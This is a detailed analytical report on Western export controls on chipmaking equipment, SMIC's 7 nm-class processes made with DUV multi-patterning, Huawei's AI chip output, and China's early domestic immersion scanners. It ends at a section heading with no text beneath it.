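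### The US rules of October 2022

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in 2022, was the first broad attempt to keep Chinese fabs from making advanced chips. It required a licence for any item under US export rules if the supplier knew the item would help make such chips at a fab in China. For logic chips, "advanced" meant roughly the 16/14 nm node and below. BIS would deny applications by default, except those for fabs in China whose owners were headquartered in the United States or a friendly country.

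BIS also created a new control category for certain tools, mainly ones that deposit thin metal films. It barred "US persons" (American citizens, residents and companies) from shipping or servicing equipment for these fabs without a licence, even if the equipment was foreign-made.

ASML could still sell immersion scanners made in the Netherlands, as long as no Americans took part in the transaction and the US content stayed low enough. American toolmakers complained that foreign competitors could take the business they were losing, and that foreign companies would "design out" American parts to escape the rules.

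The 2022 rules bear directly on China's EUV effort because they required a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for many items that would help Chinese companies build chipmaking equipment. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) explained that Chinese-made tools would make the bureau's controls on fabs obsolete. But the licence requirement covered only goods under US jurisdiction, which usually excluded parts with no American content, such as a German valve or a Japanese bearing.

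### The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023

The Dutch government told parliament that it was choosing very specific technologies to control, in which the Netherlands had a unique and leading position. The resulting *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) took effect on 1 September 2023. It requires a licence to send the listed equipment anywhere outside the EU and doesn't mention China. Its stated purpose is to keep advanced chips out of foreign weapons programmes.

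The order sets k1 at 0.25 instead of 0.35, which brings an immersion scanner down to 36 nm and inside the 45 nm limit. It also adds an overlay condition: a scanner needs a licence only if it can align a new pattern to within 1.50 nm of one the same machine printed earlier. Aligning patterns printed by two different machines is harder, so the overlay figures ASML quotes for that are larger. In practice the order covered ASML's NXT:2000i and every later immersion model, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Dutch Government publishes additional semiconductor export measures*.

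It left out the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which have the same aperture as the NXT:2000i, and so the same resolution, but align less accurately. The lower accuracy makes multi-patterning harder but doesn't rule it out. AI Futures Project notes that the NXT:1980Di can still make 7 nm chips.

Japan's controls took effect on 23 July 2023 and required export licences for 23 more types of equipment, covering cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and testing. Japan mattered because it is home to Nikon, ASML's only rival in immersion scanners, and Tokyo Electron, a leading maker of the machines that coat wafers with resist.

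### Washington reaches the older scanners

In October 2023 BIS dealt with the problem that US officials had been unable to solve in 2019. For scanners with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nm going to a fab that made advanced chips, it lowered the threshold for US content from 25 percent to zero, so a single American part was enough to put the machine under US export rules. BIS exempted machines from any country that had the same item on its own control list, which gave the Dutch an incentive to add it.

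The new rules took effect in November and brought the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i under US licensing, but only for what ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) calls "a limited number of advanced production facilities". They also covered equipment for making and inspecting EUV masks, EUV pellicles, and machines for coating and developing EUV resist. No Chinese fab had an EUV scanner, and China's own machine didn't exist yet, but BIS was already restricting supplies that a Chinese EUV programme would eventually need.

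The Dutch government used the exception a year later, when its *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) extended the licence requirement to scanners with an overlay of up to 2.40 nm from 7 September 2024. From then on, ASML applied to the Dutch government instead of the US government for licences to export these models.

| ASML scanner | Before September 2023 | From September 2023 | From November 2023 | From September 2024 |
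|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | Dutch licence | Dutch licence | Dutch licence | Dutch licence |
| NXT:2000i and later | none | Dutch licence | Dutch licence | Dutch licence |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | none | none | US licence, for advanced fabs only | Dutch licence |

The Dutch trade minister, Reinette Klever, said she made the change "for our safety", according to The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024). ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) calls it a technical change with no expected effect on the company's finances. Formally, the Dutch rule was broader than the American one because it covered every buyer outside the EU, but ASML evidently expected to keep getting licences for most of its customers.

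### December 2024 and after

On 2 December 2024 the United States added 140 companies and organisations to the Entity List. BIS also restricted the supply of foreign-made goods to nine of them and to seven that were already on the list, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). A companion rule extended US jurisdiction to more chipmaking tools made abroad, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls* (2024) explains. This further use of the foreign direct product rule could have given Washington control over much of what ASML sells to China.

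The US government exempted ASML and Tokyo Electron from the controls. The commerce secretary said the controls needed allied support to be effective (Euronews, 2024). ASML (2024) noted that the United States had added more fab locations to its restricted list, and that ASML's immersion sales to those sites might also stop if the Dutch authorities reached a similar security assessment. Until they did, ASML could still sell to a Chinese fab that American toolmakers could not supply.

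The next Dutch changes took effect on 1 April 2025. The Dutch government's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) extended the controls to tools that find defects of 21 nm or smaller on patterned wafers, some tools that measure overlay, and software that optimises DUV masks. It also required a licence for any equipment that raises the throughput of a controlled scanner by 1 percent or more. This requirement is unusual among the Dutch rules because it applies to upgrades for machines that customers already own. The government amended the order again in November 2025 through its *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025).

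In September 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which would have closed a common loophole. In November, after a trade truce with China, it suspended the rule for a year.

### What Chinese fabs could still get

By the end of 2025 Chinese fabs could still import immersion scanners, mainly the NXT:1980Di, if the Dutch government approved. In April 2026 the chairman of the US House committee on China complained that ASML planned to ship more DUV machines to China that autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026).

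Whether a fab can buy a scanner depends largely on which chips it makes. BIS applies its production controls to a "facility", meaning a building. If one line in a building makes advanced chips, the restrictions cover the whole building, but another building on the same site that makes only 28 nm chips can be free of them. BIS also said that its limits on the activities of US persons would not cover a building used only for development. However, a scanner bought for 28 nm chips can also print layers of a 7 nm chip.

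One commenter on the 2022 rules warned that Chinese fabs might resell part or all of a production line to a military supplier. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that transfers inside China already needed a licence and that equipment suppliers usually have staff on site. The staff are probably the better safeguard, since a scanner is hard to move and set up again without its maker's help. But they can watch a machine only while their employer continues to service it.

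Dutch controls do less to prevent resale. The 2023 order applies when goods leave the EU, so it doesn't cover a later sale between two companies in China. The government can attach conditions to a licence, including on how the buyer uses the machine, but immersion scanners sold before September 2023 needed no licence and so carry no such conditions.

Components are even harder to control. The Dutch order covers only parts "specially designed" for the listed machines, which leaves out ordinary pumps, valves and electronics. The US controls on Chinese toolmaking also had a gap until the end of 2025. BIS let American and allied toolmakers keep sending certain less sensitive items to factories in China that made parts for them, to give the toolmakers time to find other suppliers. Meanwhile, the factories could keep gaining experience making parts to foreign standards.

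The American and Dutch governments argued longest over servicing. Since 2022, American engineers had needed a licence to service machines at advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML's Dutch and Chinese engineers could mostly continue. In April 2024 the Biden administration was urging the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines sold to China before the Dutch controls, according to Fortune (2024). They reached a handshake agreement to limit maintenance, but the Dutch backed away after Donald Trump won the election that November, two senior Biden officials told Fortune (2025).

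### The rush to buy

Chinese companies bought heavily while they could. They accounted for about 15 percent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 percent in 2024, according to the Hindustan Times. Their share was 46 percent in the third quarter of 2023, as the Dutch order took effect, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Dutch government revokes some ASML lithography export licenses due to US pressure*.

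The Dutch government published its export restrictions two months before they took effect, and ASML then had licences to ship some of the newly restricted models until January 2024. ASML cancelled some of these shipments a few weeks before the deadline at the request of US officials, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Capital Brief's *US pressured chip equipment provider to halt China exports*. The Dutch government also revoked part of a licence for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of Chinese customers.

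Chinese fabs bought DUV scanners partly because they feared new controls, but also because they needed them to make 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips. Its share of ASML's sales also depends on how much other customers buy. That share later fell. ASML forecast that China would provide about 20 percent of its total sales in 2025, and the figure for the first nine months of 2026 was 19 percent. These later figures include servicing and upgrades, so they aren't exactly comparable with the earlier ones.

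Estimates of how many machines China now has range from under 200 to about 1,400, mostly because they count different things:

- AI Futures Project's figure of about 180 is for DUV machines that China *imported* from 2021 to 2024. It leaves out everything that arrived before or after.
- The Hindustan Times cites an estimate of at least 340 DUV machines *installed* in Chinese fabs by late 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2023.
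- The figure of about 1,400 is for ASML systems of all kinds in China, including much older scanners that nobody has tried to restrict.

The two lower figures probably refer to immersion scanners, or something close to that, since a count of every DUV machine should be much nearer to 1,400. They are also consistent with each other. If the total was at most 170 at the end of 2023, Chinese fabs added at least 170 machines in the next three years. If 60 of the 180 imports arrived in 2024, then about 120 arrived from 2021 to 2023, up to 50 were there before 2021, and at least 110 more came in 2025 and 2026. If that is roughly right, China kept adding immersion scanners quickly even after the Dutch began requiring a licence to export the NXT:1980i.

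The 340 figure is the most useful of the three for estimating how many AI chips China can make, but only as an upper limit on the machines available. Many of those machines print 28 nm chips or memory, and moving them to AI chips would mean giving up that production.

### What the EUV refusal achieved on its own

The blocked machine would not have given China an advanced chip industry. ASML's busiest later machines processed roughly 1,400 wafers a day. Even at that rate, if each wafer needed ten EUV layers, one scanner could finish only 140 wafers a day, or about 4,000 a month, compared with tens of thousands a month at a large fab.

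The refusal kept SMIC from getting a head start in learning to use EUV, which took even Samsung and TSMC years. SMIC would presumably have ordered more machines once the first one worked, as Samsung and TSMC had. The refusal also kept Chinese engineers from having a complete EUV scanner to study.

The EUV restriction has also held up much better than the rules on immersion scanners. EUV machines are easy to identify by their wavelength, only one company sells them, and China had none when the restriction began. The governments didn't restrict immersion scanners until China had already bought many. They based the limit on overlay, changed it a year later, and let some fabs buy scanners that others couldn't.

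Denying China EUV machines benefits the United States mainly by limiting the quality of Chinese chips. Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have, David Dai of the broker Bernstein told the Hindustan Times. The main reason is that they lack EUV. The number of 7 nm chips China can make depends much more on its immersion scanners than on EUV.

China had wanted its own EUV machine for years before the refusal that is often blamed for pushing it to build one, though the refusal must have strengthened the case. AI Futures Project points out that the Made in China 2025 plan made home-built EUV a goal in 2015, three years before SMIC placed its order. It dates the serious commercial effort to about 2021, after US restrictions had cut Huawei off from TSMC in September 2020 and Huawei had turned to supporting Chinese toolmakers. On that timeline, cutting Huawei off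 from its chip supplier probably sped up the Chinese programme more than denying SMIC one machine.

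## SMIC's 7 nm and 5 nm class chips made without EUV

SMIC makes its most advanced chips with immersion DUV scanners, which can't print lines at a pitch below about 76 nm in a single exposure. It uses multi-patterning to go below that limit. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (2026), a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Ahmad and Wagner found that the finest wires in those chips have a pitch of 32.5 nm.

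### Turning one line into four

The simplest kind of multi-patterning is double exposure and etch. The fab prints a set of lines at, say, an 80 nm pitch and etches them into a hard layer under the resist, narrowing each line to 20 nm. It then coats the wafer with fresh resist, prints a second set of lines midway between the first, and etches again. The hard layer now has lines at a 40 nm pitch, with 20 nm gaps between them. ASML specifies an overlay error of 2.5 nm between two NXT:1980Fi scanners. If the second exposure is off by that much, the gaps become 17.5 nm on one side of each line and 22.5 nm on the other.

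Self-aligned double patterning gets to the same pitch without printing a second set of lines:

1. The fab prints lines at an 80 nm pitch and etches them into a sacrificial material, narrowing them to 20 nm. Engineers call these temporary lines mandrels.
2. It deposits a film 20 nm thick over everything, including the sides of the mandrels.
3. It etches straight down, which clears the film from flat surfaces but leaves it standing on the sides of the mandrels as "spacers".
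4. It removes the mandrels. Two spacers remain for each one, at a 40 nm pitch.
5. It etches the spacer pattern into the layer below and strips the spacers.

The thickness of the film now sets the spacing, and a deposition machine can control that more tightly than a scanner can align two exposures. Errors in the width of the mandrels still make the spacing uneven. If the mandrels are 2 nm too wide, the gaps they leave behind are 22 nm and the gaps in between are 18 nm, instead of 20 nm each.

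Self-aligned quadruple patterning repeats the process. The fab uses the lines at a 40 nm pitch as new mandrels, narrows them to 10 nm and coats them with a 10 nm film. This leaves 10 nm lines at a 20 nm pitch, four for each line the scanner printed.

Spacers form only long parallel lines, joined in loops around the ends of the mandrels, but a circuit needs separate pieces of wire. The fab therefore exposes the wafer again through a cut mask, which has openings where parts of lines need to be removed. At a 20 nm pitch, many of these openings are closer together than the scanner can print, so the fab has to divide them among several cut masks. Each opening also has to cut one line without touching its neighbours 10 nm away. Even an opening of the ideal width can be off by only 5 nm before it damages a neighbouring line.

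Each exposure takes roughly five steps (coat, expose, develop, etch, strip), and each round of spacers takes roughly five more (deposit, etch back, remove the mandrels, etch down, strip). Fabs also add cleaning and measurement steps, and the number of cut masks varies with the design.

| Method | Final pitch | Exposures | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single exposure | 80 nm | 1 | 5 |
| Double exposure and etch | 40 nm | 2 | 10 |
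| Self-aligned double patterning, one cut mask | 40 nm | 2 | 15 |
| Self-aligned quadruple patterning, three cut masks | 20 nm | 4 | 30 |

A standard EUV scanner can print wires at the 40 nm pitch, including their ends, in one exposure. The 20 nm pitch is too fine for it, but not for a High-NA machine.

Most of the added steps happen on deposition and etching machines, a business in which American companies are strong. A fab that can't buy EUV scanners therefore needs more of the other tools that Washington restricts. TechRadar's *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SMIC made its 2023 phone chip with Applied Materials and Lam Research equipment it had acquired before the October 2022 rules.

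### The phone chips

SMIC calls its 7 nm-class processes N+1, N+2 and N+3. SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that SMIC was shipping N+1 chips. In August 2023, TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to see how they were made, found that the Kirin 9000S processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone was made on N+2. The Kirin 9000S replaced a processor that TSMC had made for Huawei on its 5 nm process, so Huawei had returned to the market with an older generation of technology than it used in 2020.

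In May 2025 Huawei launched a laptop that was rumoured to have a 5 nm chip. TechInsights opened it and found that the chip was still made with N+2, SMIC's 7 nm process (*Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology*, 2025). At the time, TechInsights was describing N+3, which had not yet been seen, as SMIC's 5 nm process. When N+3 appeared later that year in the Kirin 9030 phone processor, TechInsights classed it as an extension of 7 nm that fell well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025).

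Ahmad and Wagner measured N+3 at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. They measured TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses some EUV, at 107.7 million. Their cross-sections also show where SMIC needed multi-patterning:

| Layer in N+3 | Pitch | Likely method |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | about 32 nm | quadruple, from a printed pitch of 128 nm |
| Lowest wiring layer | 32.5 nm | quadruple |
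| Next two wiring layers | 38 and 40 nm | double |
| Fourth wiring layer | 44 nm | double |
| Gates | 57 nm | double |
| Fifth to seventh wiring layers | 80 to 82 nm | single exposure |

The methods for the gates and the fourth wiring layer are inferences from the pitch, since both are too fine for one exposure.

The wires with a 32.5 nm pitch are closer together than the finest ones Intel ships on its far more advanced 18A process, which have a 36 nm pitch, but the comparison overstates SMIC's achievement. These wires only connect transistors within a small block, and Intel can space its wires more loosely because it supplies power from the back of the chip. SMIC also gained density through layout, for instance by placing the contact to each gate directly over the working part of the transistor, where it takes up no extra room.

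Efficiency hasn't kept pace with density. Apple's low-power core does 20 percent more integer work than the Kirin 9030's fastest core while drawing 1 W instead of 4.5 W, so it does more than five times as much work per watt. Ahmad and Wagner blame both Huawei's core designs and SMIC's process. The Kirin 9030 performs about as well as the chips in top Android phones from three years earlier.

### The AI chips

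The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI accelerator in 2025, is weaker evidence of what SMIC can do. Each one combines two large pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* reports a teardown that found dies made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025) estimates that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs. Some 910Cs may contain SMIC dies, but sales of the 910C can't show how many.

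Huawei depends much more on SMIC for the Ascend 950 than it did for its predecessor, the 910C. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the 910C, and thinks Huawei probably shrank them to improve yield. The 950 is also less powerful than the 910C. McGuire takes this as a sign that SMIC is struggling to make large AI chips, which is consistent with Epoch AI's explanation.

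SMIC makes Huawei's 950 on N+3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). But in March 2026, TechInsights judged in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre chips, because yields on such large dies would be too low. Two months later, TechInsights wrote in *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) that joining smaller dies with advanced packaging could bring reasonable yields. Huawei seems to have done roughly this with the 950.

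### What the extra steps cost

Each additional exposure adds its own overlay error. Suppose one mask cuts a wire to length and another prints the vertical connection that has to meet the wire's end. If the fab aligns both masks to the same lines, each with an independent error of 2.5 nm, the cut and the connection will typically be misaligned by 3.5 nm (2.5 × √2), or by 5 nm if the errors point in opposite directions. Either misalignment takes up a large share of the tolerance on a wire little more than 20 nm wide.

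More steps also mean more chances to ruin a chip. By the rough count above, N+3 needs 90 more steps than it would if every layer were printed once, with 25 for each of the two quadruple-patterned layers and 10 for each of the four double-patterned layers. If each added step ruins 0.1 percent of the surviving chips, the 90 steps lower a yield of 80 percent to 73 percent. Each step would have to ruin almost 0.8 percent to lower it to 40 percent. At that rate an ordinary process of 500 steps would yield about 2 percent, so either these steps are much riskier than most or SMIC is losing chips for other reasons too, such as inexperience with a new process. The count leaves out the vertical connections, many of which also need several masks.

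A fall in yield from 80 to 40 percent doubles the number of wafers a fab needs. If a wafer holds 100 chips, a million good chips take 12,500 wafers at the higher yield and 25,000 at the lower one. If each wafer also needs twice as many exposures, the number of exposures per good chip quadruples. China's scanners can therefore produce far fewer good chips when SMIC uses them for AI chips than when it uses them for 28 nm chips.

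SMIC doesn't publish its yields, and outside estimates vary widely:

- Bloomberg reported about 20 percent for the largest dies of the Chinese AI chip designer Cambricon, which uses N+2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.
- Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, put the Ascend 910C at about 30 percent, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025).
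- Morgan Stanley also expected 30 percent for SMIC's AI chips by the end of 2025. That figure comes from a snippet on social media, relayed in Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* (2025).
- Industry insiders told the Hindustan Times about 40 percent for advanced chips made with older scanners, against a usual 80 percent.
- A tipster claimed 60 to 70 percent for SMIC's "5 nm" process, which others disputed, according to Sohail, in *SMIC’s Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range*.

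These figures may conflict less than they seem to, because yield depends heavily on the size of the die. If defects land at random, the share of dies without one is

yield = e^(−defects per unit area × die area)

A figure for SMIC's yield means little without a die size, because yield falls as dies get larger. In Epoch AI's example, a process that yields 70 percent on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres yields only 12 percent on a die of 800 square millimetres. The same formula gives 35 percent for a die the size of the 950's and 18 percent for one the size of the 910C's. One defect rate could therefore explain almost the whole range of reported yields, if the tipster was describing phone chips and Bloomberg was describing very large dies. That doesn't make the tipster reliable, and N+2 and N+3 surely have different defect rates.

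### How many wafers and how many chips

Estimates of SMIC's advanced output differ by a factor of two or more. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In February 2026 sources told Nikkei Asia that China could process only about 20,000 such wafers a month, according to MForum.ru's *Китай нарастит производство передовых чипов в 5 раз за 2 года?* (2026). SemiAnalysis calls its figure conservative, but it looks high next to the estimate in Tom's Hardware of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 for all nodes at 22 nm and below.

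Nikkei's sources also described a plan to reach 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years and 500,000 by 2030. SMIC shipped the equivalent of 2.9 million 200 mm wafers in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026). That is about 430,000 of the larger 300 mm wafers a month. To meet the 2030 target, China's output of advanced wafers would have to exceed SMIC's current output of all wafers, and each advanced wafer would need far more exposures. This seems out of reach without a very large new supply of scanners.

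SMIC was still the only Chinese company mass-producing 7 nm-class logic chips in August 2026. That may change, because the government has made SMIC license its N+2 and N+3 processes to its rival Hua Hong, according to Ahmad and Wagner. Restrictions that target only SMIC's fabs will achieve less once other companies can run the same processes.

Huawei's output of AI chips is growing quickly but remains small beside Nvidia's. These are Epoch AI's estimates, with computing power expressed as a number of H100s, the Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022:

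| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips | 880,000 H100s | 23 million H100s |

Huawei's total computing power is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Other estimates of Huawei's chip output are lower. For 2025, McGuire cites 200,000 chips from the US Commerce Department and 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. He was arguing against looser export controls, but he also did the calculation with 800,000 chips in 2025 and 2 million in 2026, and Huawei still reached only 4 or 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power. Some reports count dies instead of finished chips. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (Gulf News, 2025) gives a planned 1.6 million dies for 2026, which would make about 800,000 chips with two dies each.

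SMIC's wafer supply probably isn't limiting Huawei at the moment. About 140 dies of 400 square millimetres fit on a wafer, and at a yield of 35 percent about 50 of them work. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. If a fifth of the packages fail, that takes about 4,500 wafers a month. Another 30 million phone processors at a yield of 70 percent would take about 8,000 a month. The total of about 12,500 is within even the lowest estimate of SMIC's output, though other chip designers want wafers too.

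The tighter limit on AI chip production is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and supply it with data. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects this supply to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million AI chips that year use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory that China can produce in quantity. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, it might produce only about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028. Until China can make more HBM, a Chinese EUV scanner would do little to raise the number of AI chips.

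### How much further SMIC can shrink

Claims that SMIC will soon reach 3 nm without EUV rest on thin evidence. TrendForce's *"China's ASML" by 2030?* (2026) relays a report from the Chinese site Mydrivers that a Nanjing company had cut the variation in line width across a wafer from ±2.1 nm to ±0.8 nm, which might raise yields by 5 to 8 percent. Mydrivers presented this as possible progress towards 3 nm chips made with DUV. More uniform lines would help with multi-patterning, but they don't put transistors closer together, and TrendForce adds that mass production remains uncertain.

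Chinese chipmakers can still physically shrink their chips further without EUV, although Bernstein's David Dai thinks they can't. Quadruple patterning can turn an 80 nm pitch into a 20 nm one, much finer than anything in N+3. The harder part is cutting those lines and connecting them to the layers above and below at a tolerable cost. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* quotes Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights, who expects even N+3 to have significant yield problems because its wires are tightly spaced.

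Ahmad and Wagner sketch how SMIC might increase transistor density beyond its N+3 process. A chip's basic building blocks sit in rows of fixed height, so density rises as either the row height or the gate pitch shrinks. N+3 has a row height of 228 nm and a gate pitch of 57 nm. A future N+4 with a row height of 198 nm and a gate pitch of 54 nm would be 22 percent denser, at 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's 5 nm process. To make N+4, SMIC would have to remove one of the five wiring tracks in each row, move the isolating gaps between transistors closer together, and use quadruple patterning on at least one more wiring layer. Each change looks feasible, but together they would be harder than the step from N+2 to N+3. An N+5 with power supplied from the back of the chip might reach 163.6 million transistors per square millimetre.

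Most of the gain would therefore come from rearranging the layout rather than from finer printing. Dai is close to right about printing. SMIC could plausibly make a true 5 nm-class chip without EUV, but 3 nm looks very unlikely. Epoch AI expects Huawei's AI chips to move to N+4 in late 2028. It puts the density of TSMC's N3P, the process for Nvidia's Rubin chips, at 224 million transistors per square millimetre, already far above that of the N+5 process Ahmad and Wagner imagine.

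High costs may not stop SMIC from trying. Its customers can't go to TSMC, and in 2026 it has been raising its prices.

### Stacking and clustering instead of shrinking

Huawei is responding to the limit on density by stacking circuits. Its Kirin 9050 Pro phone processor, launched in September 2026, is the first to use what it calls LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two dies bonded face to face. About 50 million copper connections, at a pitch of 1.5 micrometres, join the dies. Signals can travel a short distance between the dies instead of a longer one across a single die, which saves time and power. According to Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, the upper die appears to be N+3 and the lower one N+2, although neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. In the processor's fastest core, most of the circuits that do the calculations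 are on the upper die, with their fast memory directly underneath.

Huawei says stacking raised density from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, according to Global Times' *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026). The starting figure is for the Kirin 9030 generation, which Ahmad and Wagner measured at 113.4 million, so Huawei's numbers aren't comparable with theirs. Huawei also divides the number of transistors on both dies by the area of one. Assuming the two dies are the same size, each square millimetre of silicon holds only 119 million transistors, about a quarter fewer than before. Stacking makes up for poor density and gives Huawei a faster and more efficient chip, but it uses more wafers for the same number of transistors, so it doesn't make up for a shortage of scanners.

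Large AI chips are also harder to stack than phone chips. If a fab bonds whole wafers together, a stack works only if both of its dies work. In Epoch AI's example, about half the stacks of two phone chips would work, but only about 1 percent of stacks of two 800 square millimetre dies would. Testing dies before bonding avoids much of this loss, but heat remains a problem because an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, compared with about 10 for a phone chip. Huawei's roadmap has no stacked Ascend until 2030, while Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips on a 1.6 nm-class process in 2028. Huawei can still import most of the bonding equipment, however, because export controls largely don't cover it.

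Huawei also compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them together. Nvidia's current system links 72 chips so closely that they can work almost as one. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384, and its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, links 8,192. By Epoch AI's figures for the individual chips, a full SuperPoD matches about 1,200 of Nvidia's B300 chips on paper, or 17 Nvidia racks, but it needs 128 racks just to hold its chips. It probably falls further behind in practice, because data crossing a SuperPoD has to pass through shared links that can become congested, while every chip in an Nvidia rack can communicate with every other at full speed. Programmers have to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips, using software much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, once tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips and couldn't complete a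 run, even with Huawei engineers on site.

Clustering also doesn't give Huawei more chips. On McGuire's most generous production assumptions, Huawei could build about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, which on paper would match about 10,000 of Nvidia's current racks. He expects Nvidia to build almost 300,000 racks over the same period.

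## China's first domestic immersion scanner

SMIC prints its advanced chips on immersion scanners from ASML and has no Chinese replacement for them yet. In July 2026, news came out that a state-owned company in Shanghai had started making an immersion scanner. Immersion scanners are much easier to build than EUV scanners, and ASML has sold them for about twenty years. If Chinese toolmakers struggle to turn an immersion prototype into a machine that fabs use every day, they will probably struggle more with EUV.

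### SMEE's search for customers

For a long time, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was China's main lithography company. It started in 2002 under the 863 Program, a state programme for high-technology research. In 2008 the government added the 02 Special Project, which funded chipmaking equipment.

By 2011 SMEE had a prototype of the SSA600, a "dry" scanner (with air instead of water between lens and wafer) for 90 nm chips. Intel was already moving to 22 nm. According to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, the SSA600 never reached sustained commercial sales. The site's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* describes it as in mass production by May 2025. Both could be true if SMEE can build the scanner but few fabs want it.

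EqualOcean's *SMEE and China's Attempt to Replace ASML Tools* lists SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker YMTC among the buyers of SMEE's machines. But a fab can own a scanner without using it much. In Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, an equipment executive recalls visiting a chipmaker whose SMEE machine still didn't work properly a year after it was installed.

SMEE has done better with simpler machines. Chip-packaging companies use its tools, and its spin-off AMIES makes steppers, which expose a whole rectangle at once instead of sweeping across it. AMIES shipped its 500th stepper in August 2025, according to TrendForce. Packaging needs much coarser patterns than the transistors and wires on a chip, so success in this business is weak evidence of whether SMEE can build an immersion scanner.

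SMEE's immersion scanner, the SSA800, is meant for making 28 nm chips. In late 2023 an SMEE shareholder claimed that SMEE had developed a 28 nm machine, then retracted the claim. An anonymous industry expert quoted in The Insider's *Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов, поставку которых запрещают США* says that for about ten years SMEE had been promising to have such a machine within six months. At the SEMICON China 2026 trade show, SMEE said its 28 nm system was in the final stage of customer validation, according to a post on a Chinese finance site cited in TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026).

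A government contract from December 2025 gives a better idea of what SMEE could reliably deliver. The buyer paid about 110 million yuan ($16 million) for one scanner (TMTPost, 2025). The machine uses 248 nm light and has a specified resolution of 110 nm and overlay error of 15 nm, six times that of ASML's NXT:1980Fi immersion scanner.

### Yuliangsheng's prototype

Shanghai Yuliangsheng Technology, founded in 2022, made the immersion scanner that fabs are now testing. SMIC had one on trial by September 2025. SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker with reported ties to Huawei, owns part of Yuliangsheng. Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier, but Nikkei Asia's sources say Huawei, SiCarrier and Yuliangsheng are working on the scanner together, with staff and technical help from SMEE.

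The machine is designed for 28 nm chips and could make 7 nm chips with multi-patterning (van Gerven, 2025, *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool*). SMIC already makes 7 nm chips on ASML scanners, so the new machine would reduce its dependence on imports without letting it print anything finer. Some articles call the scanner "Mount Everest", but according to TrendForce, the Financial Times report they draw on used that name for SiCarrier's EUV project.

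Yuliangsheng went from founding to a trial at China's leading fab in about three years. SMEE's earlier work must have helped, but this is still fast, and it suggests that building a prototype is no longer what holds Chinese toolmakers back.

### "Mass production" of five machines

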